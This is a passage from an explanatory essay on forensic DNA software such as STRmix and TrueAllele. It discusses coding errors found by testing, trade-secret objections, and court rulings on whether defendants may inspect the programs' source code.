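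Calibration therefore answers part of Roth's objection, because the size of the ratios can be tested with a working copy of the program and good data, without the source code. Roth mentions calibration in a footnote to *Machine Testimony*. But Butler and colleagues report that forensic analysts still use calibration methods less than simpler measures of how well a program separates contributors from everyone else, and public data are scarcest for the complex samples that defendants are most likely to dispute.

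### What testing and code review have found

In *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022), STRmix's developers Buckleton, Bright and colleagues discuss 18 known coding errors in released DNA software. They report that people found all of them by using the software, testing it or recalculating its results, and none by reading the code. Fourteen of the errors were in STRmix. Users or the STRmix team noticed three of these because a result looked odd, and found the other eleven by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the software's.

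The Queensland error shows how easily such a fault can go unnoticed. In December 2014 the state's laboratory noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person depending on whether the analyst ran an ordinary comparison or a database search. The fault was rare, but more likely when the analyst had assumed too many contributors. The developers had unintentionally encouraged this by suggesting that it was safer to guess too high than too low. They released a corrected version within two weeks. The laboratory issued new statements in 23 cases, with changes that the developers describe as minor. In another 37 cases the reported ratio stayed the same, partly because Australian laboratories report no ratio above 100 billion. The developers doubt that anyone could have found the fault by reading the code.

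An error in EuroForMix, whose code is public, had much larger effects. The developers of EuroForMix and STRmix were comparing the two programs when they noticed a four-person mixture in which STRmix gave one true contributor a ratio of more than 60 quintillion and EuroForMix gave the same person about 0.02. At one marker, that person's peaks were plainly visible, yet EuroForMix counted the marker as strong evidence that the person was not a contributor. A ratio can therefore be clearly wrong even though no single ratio is the true one. EuroForMix's main developer traced the fault to the code that handles stutter and corrected it in 2021. In a set of 13 four-person mixtures, the correction changed the ratio more than a thousandfold for 9 of 52 contributors and 718 of 3,198 non-contributors.

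Anyone could have read the faulty lines before then. Buckleton and colleagues write that they struggled to see the mistake even after the program's developer had shown them where it was. They also ran the simplest possible test, a clean sample from one person, on Lab Retriever, another open program, and found that it treated any drop-out probability below 5% as 5%.

People who favour code review usually cite the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. One of its functions dropped a marker from the calculation if the frequencies of the alleles seen there added up to 97% or more in any of four population groups. Neither the published description nor the validation materials mentioned this function, and the program didn't alert the analyst when it dropped a marker.

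After a court ordered the release of the code, defence analysts including Nathaniel Adams reran a validation sample called "pen B". The ratio they got did not match the one in the laboratory's validation document, and they traced the difference to the hidden function. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a California court that the episode showed the need for independent code review. Buckleton and colleagues reply that running the program exposed the problem, although they accept that someone reading the code could also have found it, because a comment there described what the function did.

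The two sides also disagree about how much harm the function did. In the pen B comparison it dropped three markers, for which Adams calculated ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Dropping a marker has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1, so together the omissions made the overall ratio about 2.2 times smaller. Buckleton and colleagues conclude from a wider set of comparisons by other researchers that the function tended to lower the ratios of contributors and raise those of non-contributors. They consider the effect small and do not think it systematically helped prosecutors. But an innocent defendant would want to know about even a small increase in the ratios of non-contributors.

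FST also shows a gap in the argument for relying on validation. The analysts' copy of the program did not reproduce a ratio reported in the validation document, so the laboratory's test results did not accurately describe the software the analysts had received. A validation study is evidence about the version the researchers tested, so the defence needs a way to confirm that the version used in its case works the same way.

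Code review can also produce findings that are hard to interpret. Roth cites the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester. Reviewers found 19,500 errors in its code and thought nine of them could affect a reading. The total is alarming, but a court can learn very little from it, and someone would have to run actual breath tests to see whether even those nine errors changed a result.

The developers' record of 18 errors is useful evidence that testing finds errors, but weaker evidence that reading the code does not. The developers acknowledge that the record isn't a random sample, and outsiders have rarely been able to read the secret programs because courts have usually refused them access. The open programs are a fairer comparison, and their errors did persist even though the public could read the code.

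A program could also detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did when it turned on the pollution controls during emissions tests. Researchers in West Virginia exposed this through their own tests, and a team led by the University of California, San Diego, later found the code responsible. Buckleton and colleagues fairly count this as a success for testing, but it required a test that Volkswagen's engineers had not planned for.

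### Which kinds of access would help

Roth argues that the defence should get the source code when it needs the code to rebut the program's results, but that access may not be critical if the defence can run the program freely and the makers built it to accepted software standards. The errors described above mostly support this position, because running the program revealed nearly all of them, and the code then helped people find the cause.

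*Machine Testimony* describes several other kinds of access. The defence could change the program's inputs and assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. For example, it might add a contributor or use a different drop-in rate. It could also see every earlier run in the case, by analogy with the *Jencks* rule on witnesses' earlier statements, which would matter if an analyst had tried several settings and reported only the result that helped the prosecution most. Neither measure requires the source code, and both would help the defence examine the choices that cause many of the larger differences between results.

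Independent researchers could also test the program outside any particular case, which Roth calls "tinkering". Public standards could set out in advance how developers must build and check their software. These would most help defendants who can't afford an expert, but NIST's account of auditing suggests that a standard achieves little if it only requires a laboratory to complete a study. Open-source programs would end the fight over secrecy, though EuroForMix and Lab Retriever show that publishing code doesn't mean anyone will check it. These wider measures matter because the software is used so widely that even a rare fault could affect many people. STRmix's creators said in March 2025 that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases, a figure that *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) repeats.

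Buckleton and colleagues agree that defendants should be able to have the code reviewed, but they object to experts taking it away to study with no time limit and no penalty for leaking it. STRmix's policy is to allow supervised reading under a non-disclosure agreement. Defence experts get freer access to the working program, which they can have with its manuals for 60 days at a time, to run as many tests as their resources allow.

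Abebe and colleagues also put testing ahead of reading code, but they disagree with the developers about who should choose the tests. A validation study measures performance across a broad range of samples, and a program that is right 99% of the time may always fail on the kind of sample in the defendant's case. They therefore propose that the defence choose a measure of performance, a passing mark and groups of test samples that resemble the disputed one. The program passes only if it meets that mark in every group, so good results on easy samples can't make up for bad results on hard ones.

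In their example, the disputed sample has two contributors and between 100 and 200 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA. One test group would contain two-person mixtures with that amount of DNA, another would contain two-person mixtures analysed on the same manufacturer's equipment, and a third would match the likely proportions of the two people's DNA. The defence could also combine these features. The rules of evidence would stop the defence from choosing irrelevant samples just because the program is known to fail on them.

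This is close to what NIST's reviewers want, and it would answer Roth's complaint about easy test samples. It could also check calibration within each group. Finding enough samples would be difficult. Abebe and her co-authors suggest drawing on existing validation data, and would count the program as failing if a group were too small to give a confident answer. They admit that a defence team could define its groups so narrowly that no program would pass. Judges would have to decide how similar the samples must be, and there may be very few for a faint five-person mixture. Lending the defence a copy of STRmix for 60 days doesn't solve that problem, because someone still has to make the mixtures and pay for the tests.

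## Trade secrets and the court rulings on disclosure

Judges give two main reasons for refusing to let defendants see the source code. One is that the defence hasn't shown why it needs the code when it already has the published methods and the validation studies. The other is that the code is a trade secret. These are separate objections, because whether the code is secret doesn't determine whether a defendant needs it. But courts often combine them, so that once a company has established that its code is a trade secret, the defence has to give a stronger reason for seeing it than it otherwise would.

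### What the makers claim and offer

Mark Perlin makes both arguments for Cybergenetics in the *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, dated January 2022. He says the company has spent millions of dollars over two decades on TrueAllele, and that competitors could easily copy the program if they had its code. He adds that patents cover the technology without revealing the code, and that patent litigation can cost tens of millions of dollars. Perlin doesn't trust protective orders to prevent leaks, because an expert could use what they learned in another program, and the code would no longer be secret by the time a court punished them.

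Perlin also says the defence has no use for the code, because the way to find out whether software works is to run it on real data. He estimates that one person, reading ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years to get through TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code.

These claims come from a company with a product to protect, and some are open to doubt. A reviewer would not have to read every line of the code to learn how TrueAllele handles drop-out. Perlin also says that at least ten other groups have built programs on the same basic approach, which Cybergenetics has published. He maintains that none has matched TrueAllele, but competitors evidently don't need its code to enter the market.

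Perlin says defendants can run TrueAllele on their own data over the internet for free, receive the data and settings from their case, and have their experts question Cybergenetics staff in Pittsburgh or by video call. In 2014, however, the company offered one defendant a limited set of extra tests and refused him a working copy of the program, which cost $60,000. Its conditions for showing anyone the source code are much stricter and became the main dispute in a New Jersey case. STRmix's makers also lend out their program more freely than they show its code.

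In *Machine Testimony*, Roth doubts that trade-secret law protects code that the state uses to convict people. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argues that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. She considers it unnecessary because judges can already reject irrelevant requests and use protective orders to control what experts do with the material. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* adds that the validation studies offered in place of the code come almost entirely from the software's makers. Even without the privilege, a judge could still refuse access because the defence had not shown that it needed the code.

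### Chubbs: the defence must say why it needs the code

In December 1977, police in Long Beach, California, found a seventeen-year-old dead in her apartment. Prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with her murder in 2012, after a private laboratory matched his DNA to sperm from the autopsy swabs. The laboratory estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans had the same profile. Cybergenetics then analysed a slide from the autopsy with its TrueAllele software and reported a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. Chubbs's lawyer, who said that DNA was the only evidence against him, cited the gap between the two figures as a reason to examine the software's code.

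The trial judge ruled that the code was not necessary under California's version of the Frye test, but that Chubbs needed it to confront the witnesses against him. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court in August 2014. The judge was willing to issue a protective order, but prosecutors still refused to hand over the code, so he excluded TrueAllele's results.

The California Court of Appeal overturned the trial judge's order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), which lawyers call *Chubbs*. California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless doing so would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Chubbs argued that in criminal cases the law allowed owners to ask only for a protective order. The judges replied that it made no sense to force an owner to disclose a secret, even under such an order, if the defence did not need it. They borrowed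 a test from a civil case involving the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone. Under that test, Chubbs had to make a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary to his defence.

The judges decided that he had not done so. His DNA expert, Allan Jamieson, had declared that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it. The judges took the lawyer's understanding of TrueAllele's methods as a sign that she could manage without the code. They relied on Perlin's account of the software and mentioned his five peer-reviewed studies without discussing who had written them. They also agreed with *Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that relied on two studies Perlin had co-written.

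Chubbs's constitutional argument also failed. The judges held that the right to confront witnesses did not entitle him to privileged material before trial. Because he had not shown a need for the code, they did not have to decide whether a protective order would have kept it secret.

It was reasonable to ask Jamieson what he meant to do with the code, because an expert can explain that without already knowing of a flaw. The reasoning about the lawyer is weaker, because a person can understand a published formula without knowing whether a programmer forgot to double one of its terms.

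According to a presentation by Cybergenetics, Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and received a sentence of seven years and eight months. The company also reports that it ran other programs on his data, and that STRmix gave a ratio of about 25 quadrillion and EuroForMix about 95 quadrillion. Both are lower than TrueAllele's ratio but still enormous. This kind of comparison addresses the lawyer's concern better than the court's reasoning did, although the company made the comparison itself.

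California courts may not rely on *Chubbs* because the judges did not certify it for publication. However, another California appeal court reached a similar result for STRmix in 2018, in a case about DNA from the inside of a pair of gloves. The court told the trial judge to refuse the defence the source code, the program itself and the internal validation studies of the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018). A court that withholds the program and these studies can hardly tell the defendant to rely on testing instead of the source code.

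### Pickett: access under a protective order

In June 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to produce the source code of its DNA program, FST. The judge later lifted the protective order, and the news organisation ProPublica published the code, as The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) recounts. Defendants could then cite FST as a DNA program that did something its published description left out.

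In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask. TrueAllele linked him to both the mask and the revolver, but did not identify the other man as a contributor to any sample. New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a Frye hearing, where Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code, but the judge refused.

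The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Like the California judges, it required a particularised need. It told trial judges to consider whether there was a rational basis for disclosure, including any expert evidence; how specific the request was; how to protect the company's property; and anything else relevant.

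Pickett offered much stronger evidence than Chubbs had. In a 24-page declaration, Nathaniel Adams, who had reviewed the code of both FST and STRmix, explained that he needed to run TrueAllele's code as well as read it. The defence also asked for bug reports, design documents and records of changes. Such records could matter, since Perlin mentions in his declaration that until February 2014 one of TrueAllele's calculations could understate the match statistic by about a factor of ten.

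The New Jersey judges also looked at who had written the studies. Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had carried out 36, and seven of those had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of the seven and had advised on the other. The judges objected that none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, told them that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than any of the studies.

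The court was less careful about STRmix. Early in its opinion it wrote that analysts had discovered coding errors after STRmix's makers had to reveal the code, and it later wrote that the program had produced "false results in sixty cases". It then accepted that testing had revealed the errors first. In most of those cases, the Queensland laboratory's reported ratio did not change. In *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett* (2021), STRmix's makers complained about such mistakes in the lawyers' briefs. FST gave the court firmer support, though experts still disagree about how much harm FST's hidden function did.

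New Jersey's trade-secret privilege has an exception for injustice, worded almost identically to California's. The New Jersey judges agreed that TrueAllele's code was a trade secret, but they thought a protective order could protect both the company and the defendant. They wrote that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information and was never meant to hide relevant evidence from people on trial.

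Most of the remaining dispute was about the terms of inspection. Cybergenetics had offered to let a defence expert see the code on a computer it supplied, at a time and place it chose, under supervision and video surveillance. The expert could take notes only by hand and had to give them to the company. Any breach would bring an automatic penalty of $1 million. The State later let the expert keep the notes and offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office, but it still insisted on handwritten notes, the penalty and $3 million of liability insurance.

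The judges thought these terms would prevent a meaningful review. By Perlin's own estimate, reading the code would take eight and a half years, so they reasoned that a few supervised visits with a pen and paper would not be enough. They pointed to the model protective order of the federal court in northern California, which handles many large patent disputes. That order lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic penalty. An Illinois court had also ordered access to STRmix's code without an automatic penalty.

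*Pickett* may be less persuasive in a case where prosecutors oppose any disclosure. The prosecutor in *Pickett* had already agreed that he needed only conditions to protect the company, and the attorney general's office conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. The ruling also covers only novel software at a Frye hearing, and the judges did not decide whether Pickett had a constitutional right to the code at trial.

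### What happened after Pickett

The trial judge in Pickett issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, and three weeks later the State asked for permission to appeal. The case's entry in *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of disputes over its code, ends there and records no review or result.

A federal judge in Pittsburgh had meanwhile ordered disclosure in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021). Prosecutors were using a TrueAllele ratio of 21.4 trillion to connect Ellis with a gun found in a car. The judge first asked Cybergenetics for its position. The company was unwilling to disclose the code, but prosecutors submitted a proposed protective order. The order that followed covered the version used in the case and the outside code it depended on, according to the *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (2022).

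At first, both defence teams were offered only a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. The Markup reported in March 2021 that they had since won an electronic copy that they could run and test. Perlin writes in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that lawyers in a later case acknowledged that Cybergenetics had let defence experts review the code.

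The protective order that Pickett's lawyers proposed would have let experts use the code only for his defence and kept everything they filed under seal, so other defendants might never have heard of any fault the experts found. Researchers uninvolved in the New York case could examine FST only because the judge lifted the protective order.

### Counting the refusals

Orders like these are rare. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveyed the 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to TrueAllele's code. Courts refused access in 21 of them, and the pattern was similar under different standards for scientific evidence.

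Perlin's 2022 declaration also lists 21 refusals, 14 after a hearing with expert testimony and seven without one. The company's current list also has 24 proceedings, but 22 are refusals. It includes a Georgia decision from February 2026 and leaves out *Ellis*. Besides *Pickett*, the only disclosure order on the list is from a Virginia case in which nobody moved to quash the request.

Neither the refusals nor the few orders for disclosure show whether TrueAllele is reliable. The judges were mostly deciding whether a defendant had met a legal standard, and they did not test the program themselves. Eight of the refusals on the company's list came in rulings that were mainly about whether to admit the results. The judges also did not reach their conclusions independently. Eleven of the 22 refusals came from Pennsylvania and Georgia, and many courts followed *Foley*. The New Jersey Appellate Division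 called this line of authority a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on *Foley* without looking closely at the studies behind it.

Courts sometimes refused to order disclosure for reasons that had little to do with science. In a 2016 Pennsylvania case, the judge worried that Perlin might refuse to testify if she ordered disclosure, which would badly weaken the prosecution. But prosecutors choose which software to rely on, and the trial judge in *Chubbs* had given them the choice of disclosing the code or doing without the evidence.

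Cen and colleagues describe a circular problem in which a defendant must have evidence that he needs access to the code, but can't get that evidence without access. In a 2017 Washington State ruling that comes close to this, the judge refused access partly because the defence had not specified what useful information, if any, the code would reveal. Pickett's lawyers avoided the problem by pointing to FST, which they could do only because another court had already released FST's code. *Chubbs* fits the description less well, because the judges faulted the expert for not explaining how he would use the code.

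To break the circle, Cen and her co-authors propose a test with three parts. A judge would first ask whether the person seeking access cannot prove their claim with what they have, but could prove it with everything the company has. If so, the judge would compare the benefit of the requested access with its risk to the company. The ratio of benefit to risk must be at least as high as for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. Finally, the company could offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it served the same purpose and did not lower that ratio.

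A working program, good records and computing time can sometimes replace source code, and the proposal takes this into account. But it may not help a defendant much. Its opening question is still partly circular, because nobody can know whether full access would prove a coding error until someone has looked for one.

Comparing ratios of benefit to risk could also favour the company. Suppose the minimum is a working copy of TrueAllele and, in made-up units, its benefit is 50 and its risk is 1. If the code has a benefit of 80 and a risk of 10, its ratio is 8 instead of 50, so the judge would refuse it even though it would help the defence more. The outcome would depend largely on whether the judge treated the code as part of the minimum.

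Defendants can sometimes get a software result excluded without seeing the source code. In a 2024 federal case in San Diego, described in Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial*, an analyst set STRmix to assume that five people had contributed to the DNA on a gun. The program gave a likelihood ratio of 540 million for Francisco Ortiz. A defence expert showed that there might well have been six or more contributors, and the judge excluded the result.

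### Recent rulings and the bill in Congress

Courts have continued to side with the software's makers. Louisiana's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in 2025, according to Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026). In February 2026 a Georgia judge heard expert testimony and refused Royheem Deeds access to the code.

The most important recent decision is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, from the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. Police found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identification while he was on parole. The state laboratory couldn't say whether the DNA on the gun was his, but TrueAllele calculated a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Bove (2026) wrote the court's opinion, which upheld the use of that result under Daubert.

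National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges cited 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and a false-positive rate of 0.005%. Anderson argued that he should have had the source code to test the program independently. The judges held that the existing independent testing was enough.

They had better evidence than the California judges in *Chubbs*, because five programs with no connection to Cybergenetics had produced similar ratios. This agreement makes a large error specific to TrueAllele less likely. The peer-reviewed studies are less independent, since Perlin co-wrote nearly all of them.

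The Third Circuit includes the Pittsburgh court that ordered disclosure in *Ellis*, so defendants there will probably find it harder to get a similar order. It also includes New Jersey, where state judges still have to follow *Pickett*. A defendant in Newark may now have a better chance of seeing the code in state court than in federal court.

Congress could remove the trade-secret objection from federal cases. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024. It would prevent companies from using a trade-secret privilege to withhold evidence from criminal defendants, and require NIST to set standards for forensic software and run a testing programme. None of the bills passed. A ban on the privilege in federal courts would not affect most of these disputes, because every case on Cybergenetics' list began in a state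 court.
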